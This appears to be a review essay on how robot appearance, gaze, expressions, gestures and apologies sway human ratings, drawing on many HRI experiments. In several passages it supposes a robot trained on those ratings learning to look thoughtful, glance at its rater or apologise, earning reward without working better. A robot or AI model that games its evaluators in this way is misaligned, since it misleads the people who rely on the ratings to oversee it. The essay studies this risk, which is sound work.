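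In *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality*, Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021) showed 120 people at a museum in Austria a four-minute conversation between an actor and Roboy, a child-sized humanoid robot. A hidden operator kept the robot to a script. Participants saw the conversation live, through a virtual reality headset, in 3D or on ordinary video. The live scene felt more immediate, but the presentation made no significant difference to how eerie or likeable Roboy seemed, or to whether people wanted to buy one. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-to-large effect but not a small one. Participants also only watched, so the experiment provides little evidence about trainers who work with a robot directly.

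Ratings can rise or fall when people do take part. *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction* (2022) found more enjoyment and trust with a live robot than with one on video. In *Toward User-Mediated Self-Repair in Ubiquitous Robots Through Goal-Oriented Agentic AI* (2026), people connected wires with guidance from an AI system, and they rated its trustworthiness and competence at an average of 5.74 online but 4.87 in the physical task. Online they dragged wires across a screen, while in the physical task they handled real connectors and might worry about a live current. The lower score may reflect a harder, more frightening task rather than the machine's presence.

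If video raises or lowers all ratings by the same amount, the effect cancels when a rater compares two clips, just as a shared social cue does in the Bradley-Terry model. It doesn't cancel when an evaluator compares video ratings of one robot with live ratings of another.

A change in the cue's effect itself is harder to deal with. *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction* found that video was good enough to show the effect of a polite manner, but warns that video studies may show "somewhat weaker effects". An evaluator who tests a cue with matched videos could therefore underestimate how much it will sway a trainer standing beside the robot.

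The camera angle also matters. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026), 80 people watched overhead recordings of a person following a robot and rated how competent that person would have thought the robot was. The overhead view hides most of what a face or body could convey, which should reduce the influence of appearance on ratings. But the raters had to guess the impression of someone who could see the robot up close.

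### The uncanny valley

Making a robot more human-like does not always improve people's ratings of it. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots look almost human and seem eerie. Liking then drops sharply, before rising again for a perfect likeness. Mori called this drop the uncanny valley and based his proposal on personal experience and conjecture.

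In *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, Mara, Appel and Gnambs looked for the uncanny valley, a drop in likeability for robots that look almost human. Their meta-analysis covered 49 studies published by the end of 2020, with 3,556 participants. All the studies used the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard set of robot ratings that includes human-likeness and likeability. Likeability rose with human-likeness and then levelled off about three-quarters of the way up the human-likeness scale. The analysis found no drop, but it can't rule one out because it included few very human-like robots. Half of the 131 robot evaluations had an average human-likeness of 2.61 or less out of 5, and almost none exceeded 3.5.

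Among the robots that researchers ordinarily use, human-likeness explained about 5% of the variation in likeability between samples, which is a reason to expect that making a robot more human-like would change liking only modestly. Participants rated moving robots as more human-like than still ones, but no more likeable. Robots that talked or made sounds were rated more likeable, but no more human-like. These are correlations, and the same participants gave both ratings, so some may have called a robot human-like because they already liked it.

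Studies that include very human-like faces have found the drop. In *Understanding the Uncanny* (2017), 72 people viewed pictures of 60 robots and people. The paper reports "a clear and consistent uncanny valley" in both ratings and behaviour. Participants were averse to faces with atypical features and to faces that were hard to classify as human or robot. This is compatible with the meta-analysis, since the aversion appears in the range of human-likeness that the earlier studies hardly covered.

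However, a robot's attractiveness can predict whether people accept it better than its eeriness does. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review of the uncanny valley and trust, includes a study in which attractiveness was the main predictor of whether people would accept a robot at work.

Companies are now selling humanoid robots for the home, and their smooth dark faceplates can be unsettling. In *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance* (2025), Radka, Layne and Cakmak showed 76 people across two studies AI-generated pictures of a humanoid and of special-purpose machines helping older adults with eight tasks. In the first study, 45% preferred the special-purpose machines overall and 37.5% preferred the humanoid. In the second, about 58% preferred the special-purpose machines and 36% the humanoid. One participant said the humanoid's blank black face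 resembled a security camera and felt as if it were collecting family data.

The pictures do not isolate the effect of a human shape. Participants wanted the special-purpose machine significantly more for managing medicines, getting around, climbing stairs and vacuuming. Products such as stairlifts and robot vacuum cleaners already do these jobs, so people may have preferred a proven tool to an unproven one. The difference was not significant for eating, dressing, cooking and laundry. Radka and colleagues also showed the second group pictures of three real humanoids, Neo, Figure 02 and Optimus, doing housework, and the ratings were positive overall. But all six people with disabilities on a panel at a 2025 robotics conference said they would not want a humanoid to help them with everyday tasks.

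### Expectations that a robot cannot meet

A robot's body also leads people to expect certain abilities. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes appearance as a promise, which a robot breaks if it cannot do what its looks suggest. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a design framework, argues that adult-sized humanoids lead people to expect adult-like competence, while small ones with childlike features seem less capable but easier to approach.

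Experiments with still images and models offer only limited support. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), each participant saw a picture of one of three household robots and described how they would expect it to explain its actions. The robots score about 10, 46 and 97 out of 100 for human-likeness in a public database. The more human-like the robot looked, the more people tended to expect explanations in human terms. This result doesn't show whether they would also expect it to do a job better. Because there was only one robot at each level of human-likeness, other differences between the robots could also explain the result. In *Bot Appétit!* (2025), people arranged a virtual kitchen to share with motionless robots, and a robot's size appeared to be related to how competent they thought it was. That study was exploratory, so its result is better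 treated as a hypothesis.

High expectations might raise or lower a robot's rating. If raters cannot tell whether the robot succeeded, they may assume it did what they expected, which would raise the rating of a capable-looking robot. If the failure is obvious, they may mark the robot down for disappointing them. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* warns that people may rely too much on a robot that looks more able than it is, and then feel sharper disappointment when it fails.

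A halo effect and disappointment could also occur together. Suppose people rate robots out of ten, and expect a performance worth 4 from a plain robot and 7 from a human-like one. They give the human-like robot an extra half point however well it performs, but they subtract half a point from any robot's rating for each point its performance falls below what they expected. For a performance worth 8, the plain robot receives 8 and the human-like one 8.5. For a performance worth 4, the plain robot receives 4 and the human-like one only 3.

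In this example the cue effect is +0.5 for good work and −1 for poor work. If an experiment mixed successes and failures, the two effects could nearly cancel out in the average, even though appearance had influenced every rating. The human-like body would also widen the gap between ratings of good and poor work from 4 points to 5.5, which would help a system learn from ratings of its own attempts. The same effect would make a contest between robots unfair, because a human-like robot would lose to a plain one that performed just as badly.

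Disappointment may also outlast the failure that caused it. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* cites Hancock and colleagues' finding that bad experiences reduce trust more than equally good ones increase it. A humanoid that fails often early in training could therefore keep receiving low ratings after it improves. *Humanoid Factors* predicts that appearance will matter less with time, as people adjust their expectations to what the robot repeatedly does. Someone who has watched a humanoid drop a toy fifty times will probably expect it to drop the toy again, however capable it looks.

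## Gaze, facial expression and expressive movement

Training can strengthen a robot's gaze, facial expressions and movements, unlike the shape of its body, if they raise ratings. These cues can also be useful, since a robot that looks towards a door before turning gives a bystander time to step aside. A higher rating might therefore mean that the robot has become more helpful, more appealing or both.

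### Forethought and reaction

*Expressing Thought* (Takayama, Dooley and Ju, 2011) tested two cues borrowed from film animation, forethought and reaction to the outcome. Doug Dooley, a Pixar animator, created the movements for a computer model of PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. To show forethought before opening a door, for example, the robot looked around the handle and scratched its head. After a success it raised its torso and rolled away briskly, and after a failure it sank and slumped off.

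In an online study, 273 people watched a PR2 robot try to open a door, deliver a drink, usher someone into a room and get help plugging itself in. Everyone saw two tasks succeed and two fail. For each person, the robot either always or never showed forethought, and either always or never reacted. People watched four clips that ended before the main action, then four that showed the outcome. After each clip, they described what the robot was trying to do, said how sure they were, and rated from 1 to 7 how appealing, approachable, competent, intelligent, confident, safe and superior the robot seemed.

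These are the ratings that changed significantly. Takayama and colleagues averaged the competence and intelligence ratings into "smart" because people rated the two so similarly.

| What changed | Rating | Before the change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought added | Viewer's sureness | 5.20 | 5.69 |
| Forethought added | Appealing | 4.27 | 4.83 |
| Forethought added | Approachable | 4.54 | 5.05 |
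| Reaction added | Smart | 3.86 | 4.72 |
| Success instead of failure | Smart | 3.86 | 4.74 |
| Success instead of failure | Confident | 3.96 | 4.68 |

Forethought made the robot more likeable but did not significantly change how competent it seemed. It also made viewers surer that they knew what the robot was trying to do, without making them significantly more accurate. Accuracy depended much more on the task, ranging from 84% for the door to 29% for ushering. The accuracy measure was crude, since an answer counted as correct if it contained either of two verbs expected for the task ("open" or "enter" for the door).

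A reaction raised the "smart" score by almost as much as succeeding did. Takayama and colleagues conclude that this holds even when the robot fails. Their figures fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because they average the effect over successes and failures, and the paper reports no separate comparison for failures. If the groups were equal in size, either of these hypothetical patterns would produce the published averages to within rounding:

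| What viewers saw | If reacting always helps equally | If reacting helps only after success |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, no reaction | 3.43 | 3.86 |
| Failure, reaction | 4.29 | 3.86 |
| Success, no reaction | 4.31 | 3.88 |
| Success, reaction | 5.17 | 5.60 |

If reacting makes a robot seem smarter by the same amount after success and failure, a robot that fails and slumps away seems about as smart as one that succeeds and shows no reaction. If reacting helps only after success, the slump doesn't make a failed robot seem any smarter. This second possibility seems less likely, because viewers would then have given a robot almost no credit for succeeding unless it looked pleased. But it could be true if they needed the happy movement to tell that the task had succeeded.

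Giving a failed robot credit for its reaction can also be reasonable. A robot that detects its own failure can try again, so it is more capable than one that doesn't. In this experiment, however, an animator had added the disappointed reaction, and no robot had detected a failure.

### Gaze

A robot's gaze can show people what it is attending to and when it is their turn to speak. It can also make them feel noticed. Researchers have measured these effects separately, and gaze that improves people's memory or coordination does not always make them like the robot more.

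In Mutlu, Hodgins and Forlizzi (2006), *A Storytelling Robot*, Honda's humanoid ASIMO told a story to pairs of listeners and looked at one more often than the other. Listeners remembered more of the story when ASIMO looked at them more. The abstract also reports that these listeners evaluated the robot more positively, but the paper's results don't show an overall gain in liking.

A robot's gaze can affect both how people coordinate with it and how much they like it. Mutlu, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Conversational gaze mechanisms for humanlike robots*, used a robot's gaze to signal each person's role in a conversation, such as the person it was addressing or a bystander. People took the intended role 97% of the time. Their role also affected their rapport with the robot, their sense of belonging to the group and their attention to the task. Two people could therefore rate the same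 robot differently if it had included only one of them.

*The Robot in the Room* (Fu, Abawi and Wermter, 2023) describes earlier work in which people thought a robot was more engaged and human-like when it made eye contact, and other work in which eye contact slowed people's decisions. This could matter in live training like Nexi's, where the reward could attach to the wrong movement if the robot's glance delayed the trainer's button press.

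People look away during conversation to show that they are thinking, to keep their turn or to make the exchange less intimate. Andrist, Tan and colleagues (2014), in *Conversational Gaze Aversion for Humanlike Robots*, programmed robots to do the same. Bilge Mutlu, one of the researchers, told Science Update that people interrupted a robot more often, and found it less thoughtful, when it never looked away or did so at the wrong moments. A rating of thoughtfulness would not show whether the robot was working anything out when it looked away.

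Joint attention, in which a person and a robot look at the same thing, depends on the person noticing the robot's gaze. People often miss it when a robot hands them something, because they are watching its hand. *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers* (2014) tested a robot that held on to the object until it had finished looking where the person was meant to look. The delay made people more aware of the robot's gaze and more likely to follow it. This result shows better coordination, but it does not show that people liked the robot more. Because the improvement came from the timing of the hand, adding expressive eyes to a robot may achieve little if people are looking elsewhere.

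### Facial expressions

Fu and colleagues' experiment separated the effects of a robot's gaze from those of its facial expression. Fifty people played a game in pairs, fitting shapes into holes. One player could not see the pieces and was guided by the other. A childlike humanoid robot called iCub named each shape and watched. It began each round with a happy or neutral face and looked at one of the players. Afterwards, the guide pressed a button to say whether iCub's behaviour had seemed intelligent, meaning related to the game, or random.

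| How iCub began the round | Average time | Guides who chose "intelligent" |
|---|---|---|
| Happy face | 39 seconds | 68% |
| Neutral face | 54 seconds | 61% |
| Looking at the guide | No significant difference | 70% |
| Looking at the other player | No significant difference | 59% |

The happy face significantly improved the players' speed but not iCub's rating. When iCub looked at the guide, who rated it by pressing buttons, its rating improved significantly but the players' speed did not. If iCub had been learning from those button presses, it could have earned more reward by looking at the guide, without helping anyone finish sooner. However, the gaze result only just reached statistical significance, and the guide was rating responsiveness rather than skill.

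Guides also chose "intelligent" more often when iCub ended a round looking happy (81%) than when it ended looking sad (61%). But iCub made the sad face only when a pair took longer than 30 seconds, so the guides may have been reacting to a frustrating round.

Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Reyes and colleagues in which a robot looked sad after failing to put objects into a container. The expression, which people might also read as apologetic, signalled that the robot needed help, and this helped the person and robot perform better together.

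People can also see expressions that a robot's face doesn't show. Science of Intelligence's *Friendly or hostile* describes research in which people heard that a robot behaved helpfully or harmfully and then attributed emotional expressions to its unchanged face. So when raters say a good robot looks friendly, its reputation may have affected how they saw its face, rather than its face affecting how they judged the robot.

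Researchers in Japan tested whether a facial expression could make a robot appear to think. In the early 2020s, they filmed 40 people answering questions, some of them difficult, and found that people often lowered their brows and narrowed their eyes while thinking. They gave this expression to Nikola, an android with a realistic human face, and showed videos of it to 89 people. On a seven-point scale, viewers' agreement that Nikola was thinking about its answer was 2.1 points higher with this expression than with a still face. The expression also made Nikola seem more human-like, genuine and appropriate, and slightly less eerie.

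With a smile added to the furrowed brow, Nikola still seemed to be thinking, but the effect was about half as large. The smiling version also seemed eerier than the still face, and some viewers read it as scorn or mischief.

In a further experiment, 40 students watched Nikola and a text chatbot pause for 2.5 seconds and then answer "Of course." Nikola seemed more engaged in thought when it furrowed its face, as did the chatbot when it showed a growing row of dots. This time the furrowed face did not make Nikola seem significantly less eerie or more appropriate. The displays were the same every time, so they did not indicate how difficult the question was to answer. The researchers did not ask how competent Nikola seemed, so it remains unknown whether people think an answer is better when a robot appears to have thought about it.

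### Functional and expressive movement

At Apple, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ELEGNT*, built a robotic desk lamp that can nod, lean and turn its "head". They describe the choice of movement as a reward to maximise:

$$\max\; F(\tau) + \gamma E(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the sequence of movements, $F$ measures how well it achieves the practical goal, $E$ measures how well it expresses intention, attention, attitude or emotion, and $\gamma$ sets how much expression counts. When $\gamma$ is zero, the lamp makes only functional movements. Hu and colleagues suggest measuring $E$ through people's impressions, including perceived intelligence. They designed the lamp's movements by hand, but a robot that learned to maximise this sum could gain reward by seeming more intelligent without doing its practical work any better.

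Twenty-one people from the company watched videos of the lamp doing six tasks, each in a functional and an expressive version, and rated it on six measures from 0 to 100. The expressive versions averaged 56 and the functional ones 29. The difference was clearest for whether the lamp seemed to have a character and least clear for perceived intelligence, although both differences were significant overall.

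The benefit of expressive movement depended on the task. The expressive version of the lamp scored significantly higher on every measure when it played music, chatted or reminded someone to drink water. For three practical tasks (lighting a photograph, projecting instructions and reporting that it could not reach something), expressive movement did not significantly improve perceived intelligence, engagement or willingness to interact with the lamp.

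The last of those tasks resembles Takayama and colleagues' test of reactions to failure. Both versions of the lamp failed to reach the target, but the expressive one hesitated, stretched and shook its head before saying so. The 21 participants did not find it significantly more intelligent, which counts somewhat against the idea that a visible reaction reliably makes a failed robot look smarter. However, a study this small could easily have missed a moderate effect.

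Some of the comparisons also varied more than expressiveness. In the water task, both lamps pointed at the cup and lit it up, but the expressive one also pushed the cup towards the person, so viewers may have favored it for being more helpful. In the music task, the functional lamp did not move at all, so people's preference for the dancing lamp does not show that expression improves ordinary work.

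Viewers' comments suggest why expressive movement helped less in the practical tasks. Some found it distracting or thought it made the lamp less predictable and steady. One said the lamp's attempt to gain momentum during the failed reach seemed "fake", and another expected the appeal to fade once the novelty wore off. Roboticists and people with experience in fields such as animation and psychology gave lower ratings than other participants. A team that tests its robot only on colleagues could therefore misjudge how the public will rate it.

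### Gestures that do not match the words

*To Err is Human(-like)* (Salem, Eyssel and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which people liked a robot more even though its gestures led them to make more mistakes. At Bielefeld University in Germany, 62 people put away nine kitchen items while a Honda humanoid told them where each one belonged. The spoken instructions were the same for everyone and sufficient on their own. The robot stood still for one group. For the second, it made 21 gestures that matched its words. For the third, 11 of the 21 gestures did not match, so the robot might say "up there" while pointing down.

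| | Speech only | Matching gestures | Partly mismatched gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability (1–5) | 3.69 | 3.92 | 4.36 |
| Wish to live with the robot (1–5) | 2.63 | 2.95 | 3.90 |
| Items not placed correctly | 2.8% | 2.7% | 11.1% |
| People's rating of their own competence (1–5) | 4.60 | 4.67 | 4.05 |

People with the mismatched robot made about one mistake each, compared with one for every four people in the other groups. Yet they liked their robot significantly more than people with the still robot liked theirs. If likeability had been the reward, training would have favoured the mismatched robot despite the extra errors it caused.

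Likeability did not differ significantly between the two gesturing robots, and the difference in wanting to live with them was borderline, so the result does not show that people prefer wrong gestures to right ones. The clearest comparison is with a robot that did not move, so much of the benefit may come from moving at all.

Some participants called the mismatched robot "cheeky" or said it was trying to fool them. This fits the three-factor theory, since mismatched gestures make a robot harder to predict. The drop in people's ratings of their own competence also matters for human reward. The lower ratings were partly justified, since people had made more mistakes, but the robot's gestures had caused the extra mistakes. Salem and colleagues did not ask how competent the robot seemed, so they could not tell whether people also blamed the robot.

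Helpful gestures can be hard to identify from ratings. Huang and Mutlu (2013), in *Modeling and Evaluating Narrative Gestures for Humanlike Robots*, found that pointing gestures consistently predicted how much listeners remembered of what a robot told them. But every type of gesture they tested affected how people rated the robot as a narrator. Training on those ratings could therefore encourage gestures that don't help listeners remember.

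People may be less forgiving when the robot's words are also wrong. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026), 50 men talked with Pepper as it tried to influence their choices in a survival task and a ranking of paintings. Pepper made eye contact, nodded and gestured with half of the men and stayed still with the rest. After two sessions without errors, it began to interrupt, make irrelevant remarks and give illogical reasons. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that trust fell sharply for both versions. According to Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*, Pepper's influence score dropped from 0.25 to 0.10.

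Topoglu and colleagues conclude that expressiveness can make errors more damaging to trust. The evidence for this is less direct than the evidence that errors reduce trust, and comes largely from exploratory analyses. In these analyses, two effects appeared only when Pepper was expressive: people's trust predicted whether they followed its advice, and its errors came with more activity in brain areas involved in social reasoning. These results are compatible with Salem and colleagues' findings, because a person can like a robot and still not trust its advice.

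### Does expressive movement make a robot easier to read?

Roboticists have a good practical reason to make robots expressive, because a robot often stays still while it plans and then moves suddenly. Takayama and colleagues note that even researchers have mistaken a planning robot for an idle one and narrowly avoided being hit by its arm. If a glance or a small preparatory movement prevents such accidents, it is part of doing the job well, and raters should reward it.

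A review of 27 studies gives this argument some support. Schulz, Torresen and Herstad (2019), in *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies*, conclude that animation techniques help people understand what a robot intends to do and improve their impressions of it. But the review deliberately included pilots and informal evaluations, so it is better evidence that these techniques can help than of how much they help.

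Readability also has more than one meaning. Schulz and colleagues point to work by Anca Dragan and her colleagues that distinguishes legible from predictable movement. A legible movement lets an observer work out the robot's goal early, while a predictable one is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. A robot reaching for the left of two cups might swing its arm far to the left. This makes the target clear sooner, but looks odd to someone who already knows which cup the robot is reaching for. An observer who knows the goal and one who doesn't could therefore rate the same movement differently.

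The argument from readability is strongest for cues that direct attention. ASIMO's gaze and Huang and Mutlu's pointing gestures were linked to better memory, and the handover delay helped people follow a robot's gaze. The argument is weaker for displays of thought. PR2's forethought made people more confident but not measurably more accurate, and nobody tested whether Nikola's furrowed brow helped people predict anything. Salem and colleagues' matching gestures did not reduce errors either, although the speech-only group made so few that there was little room for improvement.

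An experimenter can show that a movement is readable only by comparing people's predictions with what the robot does. Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues (2025) designed such an experiment with NICO, a humanoid robot that points at targets on a touchscreen. The arm stops after 60% or 80% of its path, and people predict where it was going. NICO uses gaze alone, pointing alone, or pointing with a gaze that matches or contradicts the arm. Each prediction is right or wrong, so the experimenters can measure readability without asking people whether they liked the robot.

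A similar test could distinguish a useful sign of thinking from an empty display. Suppose a robot sometimes pauses and tilts its head before picking something up. An experimenter could compare three versions: one that never pauses, one that pauses only when its planning software is uncertain, and one that pauses equally often but at random. People would predict whether each attempt will succeed and then rate the robot. Two differences would separate the effects:

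$$\text{readability gain} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{uncertain}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random}}$$

$$\text{display effect} = \text{rating}_{\text{random}} - \text{rating}_{\text{none}}$$

If people can read the pauses, they will predict failures better when the pauses follow real uncertainty than when they are random. If random pauses also raise the rating, people are rewarding a display that carries no information about whether the robot will succeed. The same head tilt could have both effects. The experimenter would need to check that the software's uncertainty predicts failure, and give people enough practice to learn what a pause means. Because random pauses can be confusing or annoying, the test might underestimate how much people like the display itself.

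A fourth version could replace the head tilt with a warning light that comes on when the software is uncertain. If people predict failures equally well from the light, the robot doesn't need a human-like gesture to convey that information. The experimenter should also repeat the test after training the robot on human ratings. A robot that at first pauses only when it is uncertain may learn to pause before easy movements too, if people reward it for looking thoughtful.

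## Apologies and politeness from robots

A robot that apologizes for a mistake may get a higher rating, even though the apology doesn't change how well it performed. The apology may make people like the robot more, believe that it means well, or think it more capable than the mistake suggested. One of these effects can occur without the others, since a person can be sure that a robot means well and still expect it to fail again.

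### What an apology can change

Trust repair means trying to win back trust after a mistake. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) divides a robot's perceived trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability means perceived competence, integrity means being honest and keeping to principles, and benevolence means acting without selfish motives.

Esterwood and Robert's *Do You Still Trust Me?* describes earlier work in which a robot's reliability affected its perceived ability and integrity but not its perceived benevolence. The robot's social intentions affected perceived integrity and benevolence but not ability. If an apology works mainly as a sign of good intentions, it should do little for perceived ability.

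Esterwood and Robert's 2021 experiment fits this prediction. In it, 164 people worked online with a simulated warehouse robot that fetched ten boxes and got three of them wrong. After each error, the robot apologised ("I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time"), denied the error, explained it or promised to do better. The type of response significantly affected how benevolent and honest the robot seemed, but not how able it seemed. An apology made the robot seem more benevolent than a denial did. Because every robot responded in some way, the experiment can't show whether an apology makes a robot seem more able than silence does.

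### An apologetic kitchen assistant

Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016), in *Believing in BERT*, compared an apologetic robot with a more efficient one. At the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, a humanoid called BERT2 handed people polystyrene eggs for a pretend omelette. Each participant worked with three versions and then chose one for the job of kitchen assistant:

- BERT A said nothing and dropped no eggs.
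- BERT B said nothing, dropped an egg and then tried a different way of handing eggs over.
- BERT C made the same mistake and the same correction, but it could talk. It asked whether people were ready for each egg. After dropping one it looked sad, said "I'm sorry" and warned them that it would try something different.

These are the results for the 21 people whose sessions worked properly.

| | BERT A: silent, no mistake | BERT B: silent, one mistake | BERT C: talked and apologised, one mistake |
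|---|---|---|---|
| People who chose it | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.76 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.57 | 2.00 | 2.66 |

People were significantly more satisfied with C than with B, and trusted it more. They trusted C about as much as A, which had made no mistake. The difference in satisfaction between C and A was just short of significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

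A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these choices would score C about 0.9 higher than A, even though C dropped an egg and took about 50% longer. But the sample was small, and if people had been equally likely to choose A or C, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6 would occur about 8% of the time.

People may have liked C for reasons other than its apology, because it also talked, asked questions and gave warnings. One participant said that the talking "stopped me wondering what was happening next", which is a practical benefit. People also felt less rushed with C than with A. To isolate the effect of the apology, the experiment would have needed a fourth robot that talked as much as C but never apologized.

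Hamacher and colleagues also did not ask how competent each robot seemed. They asked about "performance", and the answers did not differ significantly between the robots, but that question came from a workload questionnaire that normally asks people to rate their own performance.

At the end, BERT C asked people whether it had done well and whether it had got the job. At least nine seemed unsure how to answer. One said yes to the robot but then chose A on the questionnaire, and another wrote "emotional blackmail" on a notepad. A third felt bad about saying no and remembered the robot looking sad at that moment, though its expression had not changed. Experiments on people's politeness to machines found little consistent evidence that a machine gets kinder ratings when it asks for them itself. These few anecdotes cannot overturn that finding, but they suggest that asking might work better for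 a robot that has already looked upset.

### Trust before and after an apology

A more recent experiment, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), tracked trust from one event to the next. Thirty students at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm and a screen with a dog-like face. In one task it fetched foam blocks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in a storage area. In both, the robot first succeeded and looked glad, then failed, looked sad, apologised and asked for a second chance.

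Participants rated their trust on a 14-item scale from 0 to 100. The average was 65.3 before they had worked with the robot.

| When people gave the rating | Fetching blocks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After a success and a glad face | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After a sad face and an apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

Participants regained 44% of their lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery came from items about warmth and communication. In the fetching task, the average for these items fell to the mid-60s when the robot failed and rose to the high 70s after the apology. The average for competence and consistency fell further, to the low 50s, and rose only to the low 60s.

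Perceived competence partly recovered even though the robot had not yet shown that it could succeed. As with PR2's disappointed slump, people may have given the robot credit for noticing its own failure. But every participant received the apology, so the experiment cannot show how much trust would have returned without one. Some trust might have returned because time had passed or because people were answering the same questions again.

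If the apology did cause the whole recovery, it narrowed the ratings gap between success and failure in the fetching task from 19.5 points to 10.9. A robot trained on these ratings would still gain by succeeding, but it would gain less by being careful. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time when it works slowly and 70% of the time when it hurries, and people take off 3 points for slowness. Working slowly would then earn an average of 0.9 points more than hurrying if the robot doesn't apologize, but 0.8 points less if it does.

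Apologies may not work on some people. Naderi and colleagues looked separately at the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots and found that their trust in the fetching task fell further after the apology, though five people are too few to support a general claim. Several pessimistic participants said that quick corrective action would be more useful than an apology on a noisy building site.

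### Asking people whether an apology worked

Asking people directly about an apology can produce much more favourable figures. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (Shill, Hakim and Dey, 2024), a NAO robot answered general-knowledge questions, deliberately got some wrong and apologised for each mistake. Of those surveyed, 87% said the apology was effective in restoring trust, and 84% said their trust increased when the robot admitted its mistakes.

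These answers are weaker evidence than a change in ratings. To say whether an apology worked, people have to compare their trust with what it would have been without the apology, which they never experienced. The question also hints at the answer the researchers hope for. Rezaei Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, warns that participants may adjust their answers to suit an experimenter, with or without realising it. When people rate their trust before and after an apology, the researcher can calculate the change without asking them to guess its cause.

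Shill and colleagues also report that 77% of participants lost trust when the robot did not acknowledge an error, but their software triggered an apology after every error, so those participants were probably imagining how they would have felt. A before-and-after table covers only 19 people. Of these, 7 said the robot seemed more reliable afterwards, 11 reported no change and 1 found it less reliable. All 7 had said at the start that they trusted it completely, which left little room for improvement. Among people who saw five or more errors, trust scores shifted downwards.

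A change in ratings after an apology is not conclusive either, as the experiment by Naderi and colleagues shows. The best test compares that change with the change after the same error without an apology.

### Repeated and serious failures

*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) included that comparison, using the warehouse task again with 400 people in five equal groups. In one group the robot made no errors. In the other four it brought the wrong box three times out of ten and then apologised, denied the error, promised to do better or said nothing, depending on the group. People rated their trust before and after each error.

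Before the task, participants also rated how capable they thought the robot was of experiences such as emotions. Apologies worked better on those who gave higher ratings. For each extra point, the advantage of an apology over silence grew by about 0.29 points of trust (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.54). Esterwood and Robert conclude that the same is true of denials, but the evidence is weaker because the pattern for denials did not differ significantly from that for silence.

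This result links apologies to anthropomorphism. A robot that looks or acts as if it has feelings might benefit more from apologizing, and raters who readily see a mind in machines might reward its apologies most. However, Esterwood and Robert measured people's beliefs about the robot and did not change them, so the people who believed in its feelings may have differed in other ways, such as being more forgiving.

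An apology can also become less effective if the robot keeps failing. *Robot* (2023), an announcement from the University of Michigan School of Information, reports another warehouse experiment, with 240 people, in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes. Denials were the least effective. But the researchers measured trustworthiness only once, so the result does not show whether the first apology worked better than the third. Even an apology that doesn't fully restore trustworthiness can raise a rating enough to affect training.

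Other results do not settle when apologies stop working:

- Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three earlier studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust and three in which it didn't.
- In an experiment with 100 people, whose abstract appears on the research site CPS-VO, people's attitudes to robots made the most difference to trust repair after the second of three errors.
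- In the experiment with 400 people, the effects of the different responses did not change significantly from one error to the next.

People seem to count a robot's failures when they decide whether to use it again. In the study by Naderi and colleagues, 90% of participants would have given the robot another chance at a similar task after one failure and apology, and 63% would have done so after a second. Several of those who refused said that two errors in two simple tasks showed that the robot was not reliable enough. If so, the second failure gave them evidence of unreliability that the apology could not offset, and their lower willingness to use the robot again was a reasonable response to its performance.

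Fixing a robot's mistake may raise perceived competence more than apologising for it. In *Two is better than one*, a second robot helped after another robot made a mistake. People thought the robots were more reliable and competent when the helper both apologised and cleaned up than when it only apologised. The higher ratings were partly deserved, because cleaning up is useful work. But people also thought the robots were more competent when the helper did both than when it only cleaned up. The cleaning would not explain that difference, so the apology may have raised perceived competence directly.

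There is less evidence about how serious an error can be before an apology fails. Shill and colleagues cite work by Stiber and Huang in which more severe errors drew faster and stronger reactions, but that work concerns errors, not apologies. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, have published a plan to test severity online with 160 people. A warehouse robot will either deliver a box late or bring the wrong one, which loses more points, and will then give a plain or a humorous apology. They expect humour to help after the minor error and to help less, or even backfire, after the serious one. Because every robot will apologise, the experiment can compare the two styles but cannot show how much an apology helps at either severity.

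The robots in all these experiments also failed in ability, the quality that an apology seems least able to restore. Esterwood and Robert (2022) note that research on robots had not explicitly examined violations of benevolence, such as a robot undermining one teammate to help another. An apology might matter more in those cases, because people would doubt the robot's intentions.

### Liking a robot that makes mistakes

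*To err is robot* (Mirnig and colleagues, 2017) found that people can like a robot more when it makes errors. Hamacher and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Biswas and Murray in which occasional errors made a humanoid seem more likeable and more human-like. In a study by Salem and colleagues, people also liked a robot with partly mismatched gestures more than a still one, although the mismatched gestures led them to put more items in the wrong place.

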